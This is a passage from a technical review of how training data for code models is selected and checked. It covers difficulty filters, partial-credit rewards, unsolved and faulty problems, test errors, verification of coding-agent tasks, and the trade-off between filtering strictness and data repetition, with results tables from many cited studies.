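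A third approach predicts which problems will give mixed groups, so that the model attempts only those. *MaPP* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the algorithm keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate and favors problems with intermediate rates. But at the start of training, the algorithm has no results to base these estimates on.

ThinkPrior gets its first estimates from a smaller model, which makes 16 attempts at every problem. Because these attempts come from a different model, the algorithm counts them as only four attempts by the model in training, then adds that model's own results as they arrive. It also accounts for uncertainty about the pass rate. If a problem's pass rate is known to be 50%, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of being mixed. If the pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average chance is only 78%.

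ThinkPrior reduced uninformative groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same method starting from no information. Final accuracy did not clearly differ over 16 runs of each. ThinkPrior combined with DAPO reached the same accuracy with 10.6% fewer answers from the main model, a saving of about 875 answers per run. However, the smaller model first had to write 4,000 answers, so the method is worthwhile mainly when developers reuse the estimates. The experiments covered only mathematics.

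Developers can also change the reward so that fewer groups are uninformative. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding agent whose reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the cost of the attempt. If all the attempts in a group pass, their rewards can still differ, so the model can learn to succeed at lower cost. If they all fail, the penalty favors lower-cost failures, which doesn't help the model find a solution.

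### Scaling Data Difficulty: harder and newer contest problems

In *Scaling Data Difficulty*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested whether harder coding problems give better results. The researchers, at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, built MicroCoder, a set of 13,300 programming-contest problems. They took some from open datasets but collected most of the difficult and recent ones themselves, mainly from AIZU, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis.

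They rated difficulty with GPT-4o, which gave each problem five scores from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the algorithmic thinking | 45% |
| Difficulty of the implementation | 35% |
| A dimension abbreviated as OD | 10% |
| Difficulty of understanding the problem | 5% |
| Breadth of knowledge required | 5% |

The rating is the weighted average of the five scores, then averaged over three separate assessments. In one example, a problem about manipulating a grid scored 3 for algorithmic thinking, implementation and OD, 4 for understanding and 2 for knowledge. Its weighted average of 3.0 places it among the hardest 30% of problems.

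To relate the ratings to pass rates, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt a sample of LiveCodeBench problems four times each. They chose rating cutoffs that gave the same proportions of easy, medium and hard problems as the model's results. Problems rated below 2.5 counted as easy, and those above 2.75 as hard.

A further check suggests that the ratings mostly identify the right problems, which matching the proportions doesn't guarantee. Removing every problem rated below 2.5 eliminated 30% of the problems, including more than 65% of the easy ones. The share of easy problems fell from about 40% to under 20%.

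The main experiments trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts per problem. The comparison datasets were APPS and CodeContests, two older collections of human-written problems; DeepCoder, a widely used set of contest problems; and two versions of KodCode, whose problems are machine-generated. The test problems came from LiveCodeBench and appeared after the model's training data ended. These are the results with DAPO:

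| Training problems | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 91.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 | 36.6 |
| CodeContests | 89.5 | 32.2 | 8.4 | 35.4 |
| KodCode RL | 90.7 | 36.1 | 9.1 | 37.1 |
| KodCode Instruct | 92.4 | 34.6 | 8.7 | 37.0 |
| DeepCoder | 90.1 | 32.2 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| MicroCoder | 93.0 | 41.3 | 12.2 | 40.7 |

MicroCoder led DeepCoder by 4.4 points overall. Most of the practical improvement was on medium problems, where the gain was 9.1 points, compared with 2.9 on easy problems and 2.2 on hard ones. Li, Lv and colleagues emphasize the 22% relative gain on hard problems, but the model still failed almost nine times out of ten on them. With GRPO, the overall lead over DeepCoder was only 2.0 points.

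The paper concludes that MicroCoder's advantage grows with the model's ability, but the results support this only up to 4 billion parameters. The lead over the best other dataset was 2.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.6 at 4 billion, 2.2 at 8 billion and 2.6 at 14 billion. These figures show no clear trend with size, and the models are hard to compare because they had different limits on answer length and one came from a different developer.

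### Difficulty or freshness?

MicroCoder's problems are both newer and harder than those in the comparison datasets. Newer problems could help because the model is less likely to have seen them or their solutions in pretraining. The datasets also differ in their sources, tests and formatting, so the main comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from difficulty.

A separate experiment isolates the difficulty filter. Li, Lv and colleagues applied it to two existing datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version:

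| Training problems | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder | 84.9 | 27.9 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| OlympicCoder, filtered | 81.4 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.1 |
| KodCode | 80.8 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| KodCode, filtered | 81.4 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 |

The filter raised the score by 1.7 points in both cases without adding new problems. The gains were on medium and hard problems, and with OlympicCoder the score on easy ones fell. This is good evidence that filtering by difficulty helps, although the effect is much smaller than MicroCoder's 4.4-point lead over DeepCoder. The two figures come from different models and datasets, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of freshness.

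The researchers did not compare old and new problems of equal difficulty from the same sites, so they could not measure the effect of freshness. Similarity to the test may also explain some of MicroCoder's lead over DeepCoder, since MicroCoder and LiveCodeBench both include AtCoder problems. But similarity to AtCoder can't explain the whole lead, which was larger on LeetCode problems (6.0 points) than on AtCoder ones (3.6), although LeetCode isn't among MicroCoder's main sources.

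The filter may help because harder problems teach the model more, or only because it removes problems that the model already solves every time. Comparing the results of training on the filtered data with those of training on a set that excludes only the always-solved problems would distinguish the two explanations.

### Partial credit for tests passed

When every attempt at a problem fails, one remedy is to reward partly correct programs. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests then gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 0, so the failed attempts usually get different rewards and produce a gradient.

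Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this partial credit with the usual all-or-nothing reward. They trained three models on problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode for 768 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average results on held-out problems from both sources:

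| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing (%) | Pass@1, partial credit (%) | Pass@16, all-or-nothing (%) | Pass@16, partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first with partial credit, but the version trained with the all-or-nothing reward caught up. Pass@16 ended about 2 points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. Partial credit also didn't help the model solve many new problems. In the first comparison, for 97% of training problems, either both versions of the model could solve the problem or neither could.

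The researchers traced the weak result to the share of tests passed, which can be higher for a program that is further from a correct solution. One problem asks for a program that replaces each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided by each entry passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Partial credit rewarded this program and penalized another that was closer to the correct method but failed every test because of a logical error.

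To see how common this was, they took 392 problems on which every attempt had failed and used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failures. For 318 of these problems, some programs needed only small repairs, while others used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or relied on shortcuts. In 36.5% of those 318 cases, the best program with one of these deeper flaws passed more tests than the best repairable one.

A trial update on the 392 groups barely changed the probability of a correct solution, because the effects of different attempts largely cancelled out. Partial credit produces a gradient where all-or-nothing rewards give none, but following that gradient often doesn't make a working program more likely.

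### Problems the model almost never solves

Problems with very low pass rates may be worth keeping, even though the formulas favor dropping them at least temporarily. A rare success can show the model a method it hardly ever uses, and a problem that is too hard now may be useful later. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO, by making the same number of attempts at every problem, discards most groups from hard problems and concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead adapts the number of attempts to each problem.

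Extra attempts can't help if the pass rate is exactly zero. A problem may also remain unsolved because its tests are wrong, in which case training won't help.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for keeping unsolved problems. It turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it using GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards made no progress.

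The researchers then trained the model with partial credit for about 100 steps and switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For the next 450 steps or so, fewer than 1% of its programs passed. Then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. With 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, the model made roughly 346,000 attempts in those 450 steps. A developer who selected puzzles by pass rate would have dropped them long before the pass rate rose.

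This success seems to conflict with the results of Li, Liu and colleagues, who found that giving partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing rewards barely changed the final scores. The choice of problems probably explains the difference. Sun and colleagues trained on 742 puzzles from a single family, so a method that solved one puzzle helped with the rest. Contest problems are more varied, so a rare success on one may not help with the next. Sun and colleagues warn that a large mixed collection dilutes the signal from its hardest problems.

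The recipe also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a fully correct program despite partial credit.

Related, easier problems can take the place of partial credit. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded, and neither ordinary training nor three methods meant for scarce rewards helped. But when half of the training problems used smaller networks, with five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

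Not every easier problem prepared the model for harder ones. Training on networks with two branches taught the model to explore only two, and training on branches of two points taught it to look up the answer without searching. Sun and colleagues had a similar result with two intermediate families of puzzles that were about equally difficult. Only the family that also involved matching patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles.

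In the network experiment, training on the unsolved problems also helped. A model trained only on the smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones, while a model trained on both sizes solved about 85%. The large networks became useful only after the model had learned to search by training on the smaller ones.

Supplying part of the answer can also make an unsolved problem useful. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adds the beginning of a reference solution to the prompt and adjusts how much of the solution it includes until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. This requires a correct solution, which many contest problems have.

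The evidence against keeping unsolved problems comes mainly from large, varied collections. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, most of the unscreened sample consisted of tasks that the screening model had never solved, and training on that sample brought no improvement. The easier tasks evidently didn't help with the rest the way the smaller networks helped with the large ones, perhaps because there were too few easier tasks or because they required different skills. For a collection like this, setting the unsolved tasks aside and retesting them as the model improves probably makes more sense than training on all of them from the start.

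## Telling hard examples from faulty ones

A model may fail a problem every time, even if it isn't hard, because the description leaves out a requirement or the tests reject correct programs. In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong solution can raise the loss just as an unfamiliar algorithm does. A rule that selects examples with high failure rates or high loss therefore keeps faulty examples along with hard ones.

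The share of errors can be large even when most of the pool is sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems are faulty and the model never solves them. If it also never solves 10% of the 950 sound problems, the unsolved group contains 50 faulty problems and 95 sound ones, so about a third of it is faulty. With a faulty share f in the whole pool and an unsolved share h among the sound problems,

faulty share of the unsolved group = f / [f + (1 − f)h]

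The share of unsolved problems that are faulty rises as the model improves. A stronger model that fails on only 2% of the sound problems leaves 19 of them unsolved, along with the same 50 faulty ones, so 72% of the unsolved problems are faulty.

A fault rate of 5% may be too low for synthetic data. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write contest problems with solutions and tests. They removed the 36.9% of problems on which GPT-5 scored zero, assuming that most were ambiguous or incomplete. When people checked 150 of the fine-tuning tasks, they still found that 10% were not well defined and 12.7% of the chosen solutions were wrong.

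Human-written problems can have faults too. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) discarded one of its hard programming questions because rounding made the checker reject programs whose logic was correct.

*DRIVE* (2025) tests a fine-tuning recipe that trains a model on one part of the data, has it attempt the next part, and keeps only the examples it fails on. This reduced 1.27 million prompts to 470,000 and gave slightly worse results than the full set. Any errors in the smaller set evidently did not make it useless for training, but the experiment doesn't show how many there were.

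### Does the answer fit the task?

In synthetic fine-tuning data, the answer sometimes has little to do with the task. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) can rate such a pair as very hard. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, therefore reverse the comparison and measure how much reading the answer helps a model predict the task. For a question Q and an answer A, their score is

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

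RMI stands for reverse mutual information and PPL for perplexity, so the score is how much the question's loss per token falls when the model is given the answer first.

A low RMI suggests that the question and answer don't match. One question in the data was just "Hi!", and its answer began with the stray word "compensated" before offering help with Python. This pair had an RMI of −0.13, so reading the answer made the question slightly harder to predict.

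A very high score is also a bad sign. Another question asked how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", which is meaningless, and the answer repeated the invented terms above some generic code. This repetition made the question easy for the model to predict. The pair's RMI was 3.37, which means that the answer reduced the question's perplexity by a factor of 29.

The selection has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into ten groups by perplexity, because a question that is already predictable has little loss left to remove.
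2. Rank the pairs in each group by RMI, using a strong model.
3. Repeat the ranking with a weak model.
4. Keep the quarter of pairs that the strong model ranks highest relative to the weak one.

The idea is that both models notice simple repetition, while only the strong model recognizes a sensible but demanding pair.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 310,000 synthetic pairs, using DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both as the strong model and as the model to fine-tune:

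| Pairs used for fine-tuning | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 59.5 |
| Random quarter | 73.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 57.7 |
| Quarter with the highest IFD below 1 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 54.8 |
| Quarter with the lowest RMI | 72.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| Quarter with the highest RMI | 73.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| RMI between the 50th and 75th percentiles | 77.4 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 58.5 |
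| QAQ | 77.4 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 58.7 |

Selecting pairs by IFD did worse than selecting them at random on all four benchmarks, as one would expect if many of the "difficult" pairs were faulty. Training on the quarter of the pairs that QAQ selected nearly matched training on the full dataset.

Comparing two models added almost nothing to the simpler rule of keeping the 50th to 75th percentiles of RMI, although it avoids choosing that range by hand. The explanation of why the comparison works is also doubtful. If it were right, keeping the pairs that the weak model ranked relatively high should have given poor results. It did on HumanEval (71.3%), but on MBPP it gave 74.9%, more than QAQ. QAQ also worked about as well when the researchers replaced the weak model with one better at code than the strong model.

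On a second synthetic dataset, QAQ beat random selection on MBPP, 68.3% to 63.8%, but scored slightly lower on HumanEval. All these results come from single runs, and for code the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint. The evidence therefore supports removing mismatched pairs more strongly than it supports the two-model ranking.

RMI also can't detect an ordinary bug. If the binary search `find` set `lo` to `mid` instead of `mid + 1`, it would loop forever on some inputs. A model could still infer the task from the code, so RMI would barely change. Finding this error requires running the program.

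### False passes and false failures

Tests can pass a wrong program (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false failure). He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In their example of a poor solution that passes, the task is to add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A program that retraces each path is fast enough on random trees, so it fails only if the tests include a large, chain-shaped tree.

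Both errors distort the pass rate. If a model's true pass rate is p, a share α of its wrong programs pass and a share β of its correct ones fail, then

measured pass rate = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

False failures make a problem look harder than it is. If a model writes a correct program 50% of the time but the tests fail 82% of correct programs, the measured pass rate is 9%, assuming no wrong programs pass. False passes make an unsolved problem look solvable, and reinforcement learning then rewards the model for wrong programs.

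In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on problems from CodeContests. They wanted to reward models for writing fast programs, and needed tests that would reliably reject incorrect ones. For each problem, they had a language model write ten programs that generate test inputs. To get the expected outputs, they ran human solutions known to pass the original tests, and accepted a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two of these solutions agreed on every output.

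In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 had received new tests. The new tests cut the average pass rate of incorrect human solutions from 8.27% to 2.11%. The number of problems where this rate exceeded 5% fell from 81 to 27.

This is a large improvement for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, and its wrong programs pass as often as the wrong human-written ones did on average. The chance of at least one false pass then falls from 50% to 16%.

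But the average share of "correct" solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The starting figure was so high because the researchers had already removed solutions that failed the original tests. Failing a new test can mean that the solution has a bug the old tests missed, that the new test is invalid, or that the problem allows several answers and the checker accepts only one. The researchers inspected individual problems to find out which:

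| Problem | Incorrect solutions passing, before / after (%) | "Correct" solutions passing afterwards (%) | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9 / 0 | 98.3 | The new tests caught three faulty solutions that had counted as correct |
| 20 | 0 / 0 | 92.7 | A valid unusual case revealed real bugs |
| 97 | 27.6 / 0 | 48.0 | An input broke the rules stated in the problem |
| 67 | 5.3 / 0 | 11.8 | The inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time |

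If a model were trained with the new tests, problem 67 would look extremely hard, but only because the tests are unsuitable. The false-pass figures don't show this, since they fell to zero for problems 97 and 67 just as they did for 103.

Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the new tests. They removed tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions ran out of time or more than 40% crashed or gave wrong answers, up to a limit for each problem. They then dropped any problem where more than a quarter of the correct solutions still failed or more than 5% of the incorrect ones still passed. This stage reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

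Such filtering can also remove the hard problems a developer most wants. Chambon and colleagues warn that dropping every problem on which the new tests exposed errors would leave mostly easy ones, so they allowed some disagreement. They kept Problem 77, for example, even though the new tests failed about a fifth of its "correct" solutions, because manual inspection suggested that the problem was hard and had details the original tests had missed.

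### Checking tasks for coding agents

Tasks for coding agents can fail in more ways, because each needs a working copy of a software project as well as a description and tests. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, create such tasks by removing a working feature from an open-source project and asking an agent to rebuild it. The original code serves as the reference solution. They discard a task if it fails any of these checks:

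- Execution: they run the tests in six fresh copies of the environment. The two copies without the feature must fail, and the four with the original code must pass. Repeating the runs also exposes tests with unstable results.
- Leakage: an agent searches caches, compiled files and installed packages for remains of the deleted code. They reject the task if the agent could use what it finds to avoid the work.
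- Agreement: an agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent judges each solution against the description. They reject the task if the review reveals a false pass, a false failure or another fault in the tests.
- Mixed results: a leading model makes several attempts, and at least one must pass and one must fail.

The last check removes faulty tasks, but also sound ones that are too easy or too hard for that model. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the cause can't be determined from the results alone.

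The checks left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. Reinforcement learning on them improved Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on all five outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which tests repairs to software projects, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ProgramBench, where the tasks are to write whole programs, the share of tasks on which the model passed at least 95% of tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

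To measure the effect of checking, the researchers also trained the model on smaller samples of the checked tasks and on about 8,000 tasks taken before cleaning and filtering:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE (%) | CodeMidas validation tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1 | 43.2 |
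| 5,545 checked | 21.7 | 44.7 |

A thousand checked tasks did at least as well as 8,000 unchecked ones. The validation tasks came from the checked collection, which favors the models trained on checked tasks, but DeepSWE is independent of that collection. On SWE-bench Pro, another outside benchmark, the full checked set led by only 0.6 points. The unchecked tasks still produced more than half of the total gain on DeepSWE.

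The unchecked set skipped every check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing faults. Some of the gain probably came from removing tasks that the model always or never solves, which give GRPO no training signal even when they are sound.

Discarding every unsolved task can remove valid tasks that are hard. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter and notes that its pass rates depend on the agents and computing budget used to measure them. A task that one agent never solves may therefore be solvable by another, or by the same agent with more time.

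*FailForge* (2026) shows that some of these tasks are worth recovering. It gives a coding agent general strategies for tasks the agent has repeatedly failed and has it try again. It then removes the strategies from the records of successful attempts and adds those records to the fine-tuning data. This raised pass@1 from 59.6% to 66.2% without changing the rest of the data, so the whole gain came from tasks that a filter for unsolved problems would have discarded. The strategies had to be general, because pass@1 fell to 63.6% without a check for hints that nearly gave away the solution.

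### When removing wrong solutions hurts

The obvious remedy for wrong solutions in fine-tuning data is to run them and discard the failures. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, tried this at NVIDIA and got worse results. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 445,618 solutions to CodeContests problems, each with its reasoning, and ran them on up to 50 tests per problem. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the data:

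| Solutions used | Number | LiveCodeBench (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Only those that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The full set was almost three times as large as the filtered one, so its 7-point lead may partly reflect the amount of data. The comparison between passing and failing solutions is more surprising because those two sets were the same size. Training on the failing solutions gave a score 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than training on the passing ones, though the difference on CodeContests was tiny.

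Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems. Filtering for correctness can therefore make a dataset much easier. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the teacher solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. With one solution per problem, hard problems make up only 20% of the correct solutions but 80% of the incorrect ones. The student may learn more from a long, mostly sound attempt at a hard problem than from a correct answer to an easy one.

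This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. DeepSeek-R1 writes longer reasoning for harder problems, so the failing solutions probably contained more text. Some may also have been correct. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier audit of CodeContests, the source of the tests here, which found that the tests for more than 4,000 problems reject nearly all correct submissions. A cleaner experiment would check the tests first, then compare a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length for each problem.

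Later experiments used other designs and gave mixed results. Guha and colleagues found no clear gain from answer filtering. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), removing solutions that failed their tests improved pass@1 on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and DS-1000, but made little difference to how many problems the model could solve in several attempts. That comparison used one training run per version and didn't hold the amount of training fixed.

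Wu and colleagues report the clearest opposing result. They had several models solve each synthetic problem, took the most common output for each test input as the correct one, and kept the solution that did best on the resulting tests. Fine-tuning on 64,000 tasks with these verified solutions gave 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for the same number of tasks with unverified solutions.

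The two findings are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues lost hard problems when they removed wrong solutions, whereas Wu and colleagues looked for a better solution to each task and kept the number of tasks the same. Correct solutions are probably better training data when the problems stay the same. However, searching for better solutions takes a lot of computation. Verifying 200,000 examples took 1.6 million generated solutions and 24 million program runs. The search can also fail when several models make the same mistake and outvote a correct answer.

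NVIDIA has since returned to filtering. The code data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws partly on problems from *OpenCodeReasoning*. Where tests were available, the company kept only solutions that produced correct code. For problems without tests, it generally chose longer reasoning, assuming this meant a more thorough analysis.

How much error a developer can accept also depends on the training stage. A wrong solution may still contain useful reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning, a wrong test output can reward incorrect programs and penalize correct ones each time the problem comes up. Wu and colleagues therefore reserve their most thoroughly verified problems for reinforcement learning.

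## How the best selection depends on data supply, model strength and training budget

Even after a developer removes the faulty examples, the best threshold for quality or difficulty depends on how much data the developer has, how capable the model is and how long it will train.

### Hard examples for large datasets, easy ones for small

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of data supply on a perceptron, a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. A perceptron classifies points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. A "teacher" perceptron labels P random points as +1 or −1, and a "student" perceptron tries to recover the teacher's boundary from these labeled points. Each point has N coordinates, so the ratio P/N measures how plentiful the data is.

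To rank the points by difficulty, the researchers briefly train a probe, a rough first student with weights J. They then compute the margin of each point x with label y:

m = y(J · x)

A point with a large margin is easy because it lies far from the boundary on the correct side. If J is (1, 0), a point at (2, 1) with label +1 has a margin of 2, while a point at (0.1, 1) with the same label has a margin of 0.1 and counts as hard. A new student then trains on only the hardest or easiest part of the data.

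Keeping the hardest training examples works better than keeping a random sample if data is plentiful. When data is scarce, it works worse than random, and keeping the easiest examples is best. Easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary lies, and hard examples determine its exact position. A model trained on little data needs the rough position first, but a model with a lot of data can learn the rough position from almost any sample.

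Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a neural network that classifies small photographs, but they did not test language models or code. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved both halves of the result in a similar mathematical setting, using a slightly different rule for keeping hard examples.

The theory assumes that every label is correct, so none of its hard examples are faulty. It also depends on ranking examples accurately. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by score generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, and that most such methods then do worse than random selection. Difficulty scores for code often disagree, which is a reason to avoid very small selections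 based on any single score.

### What repetition costs

A strict filter leaves less data for the same training budget. If a developer plans to train on 100 billion tokens and the filter leaves 10 billion, the model must train on each remaining token ten times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on web text to measure what such repetition costs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that passed over 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated data:

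D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. For a pool of 10 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens trained on (billions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 10 | 100 | 78 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 |
| No limit | No limit | 160 |

Ten passes over the filtered data are about as useful as 78 billion fresh tokens of the same quality. As a rough guide, filtering is worthwhile at ten passes if a filtered token is at least 1.3 times as useful as an unfiltered one. At 40 passes, it would have to be 2.7 times as useful.

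After too many passes over the same data, a model starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula doesn't account for this harm. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes a newer formula that adds a penalty for it. The penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the dataset grows.

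In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating code data. They mixed a fixed set of code files into web text, repeated the files between one and seven times, and kept the total number of training tokens constant. Loss on new code was lowest at four to five passes, compared with five to six for mathematics and three to four for medical text.

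Each extra pass also replaced web text with code, so the model saw more code in total, and the results don't show that a fifth pass is as good as new code. When the researchers held the share of code constant, repeated code gave a higher loss than the same amount of new code. They measured only loss, not whether the models wrote working programs.

The best number of passes hardly changed with the amount of unique data. It rose slightly with model size if the training budget grew in proportion to the model, but fell if the budget stayed the same. Developers normally reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, and models tolerated more repetition when this reduction came later.

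Developers of large models now routinely train on the same code more than once. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company had 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code and trained on 8.4 trillion, an average of 2.3 passes. A short test of a filter may use each file only once even after strict filtering, so it doesn't measure the harm from repetition. Reflection AI therefore shrinks every data source in proportion to the length of the test. A run with a hundredth of the final training tokens gets a hundredth of the code, about 36 billion unique tokens, and repeats it as often as the full run would.

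### How strict a filter should be

The diminishing value of repeated data suggests that filters should become looser as training gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) showed this for models that match images with captions. A standard filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. Models trained on the filtered pairs did better in short runs, but the unfiltered pool gave better results after about 450 million training examples. By then, a model trained on the filtered pairs had seen each one about 35 times.

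Repetition may not be the only reason. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a similar trend for text even when models saw each document once. The best share of web pages to keep rose from the top 3% with the least compute to the top 30% with about a thousand times as much. The paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier text that would hold back a small one. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear trend in similar experiments after accounting for random variation, and attributes the difference to the other study's reliance on extrapolation.

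Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the strongest case against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a web archive, applied five filters to it, and trained models of different sizes until more passes stopped helping or their compute budget ran out. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered sets. Even documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model that trained for long enough.

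This took a lot of compute relative to the amount of data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without filtering might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 300,000 times the compute used to pretrain Reflection AI's model, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. The experiments measured loss on ordinary text and did not test performance on code.

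*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that strict filtering still helped at more realistic budgets, where ten passes over the top tenth of a web dataset beat one pass over the whole dataset. This required stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorization. With the standard setting, a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on ten passes over a smaller sample scored 48.9% on a set of language tasks, compared with 55.0% when trained on the same number of tokens without repetition. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3%.

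The two results are compatible because compute was the limit in one study and data was the limit in the other. Fang and colleagues gave both datasets the same number of training tokens, which was too few for more than one pass over the larger one. Mohri and colleagues let the models repeat all the data until they had learned most of what they could from it. Strict filtering suits a developer who doesn't have enough compute to train on everything, while loose filtering suits one who has run out of new data. Fang and colleagues also expect a looser filter to win when data is much scarcer than compute.

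The code experiments are consistent with this pattern, though none covers such a wide range of budgets. Phi-1's strict filter improved results even though the model trained on the same files about 12 times, while UltraData-Code's selection was large enough to avoid most repetition in its 100-billion-token run. Developers of larger code models may run short of data sooner. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds that code models need considerably more training data per parameter than models of ordinary text, which makes each discarded file a greater loss.

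### Breadth against quality

A filter can also make the data narrower, because it tends to keep files that fit a particular definition of quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a widely used quality filter for web text with a method that selects only for breadth.

Their method turns each document into an embedding and favors documents unlike those it has already chosen. The leverage score of a new document is

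ℓ = Σᵢ zᵢ² / (sᵢ + λ)

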